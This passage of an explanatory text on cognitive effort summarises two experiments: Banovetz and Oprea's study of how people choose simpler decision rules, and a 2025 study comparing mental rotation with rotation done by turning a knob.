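Experimenters can also remove some of the mental work from a task and see whether behaviour changes. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, gave people repeated choices between uncertain options, where the best rule requires keeping track of past events. Most people used simpler rules with fewer states, often earning less as a result. When the computer kept track for them, they switched to the complex optimal rules. This is strong evidence that the mental work of tracking events had held them back. If they had simply preferred the easier rules, they would have kept using them.

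*Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading* (2025) compares mental work with physical effort that the experimenter controls. People could rotate an object in their heads or turn a knob to rotate it on a screen. They used the knob more when the object was complex and less when the knob was stiff. In the first experiment, a stiff knob also took longer to turn, so people may have been avoiding the delay rather than the effort. The researchers designed a second experiment to separate the two.
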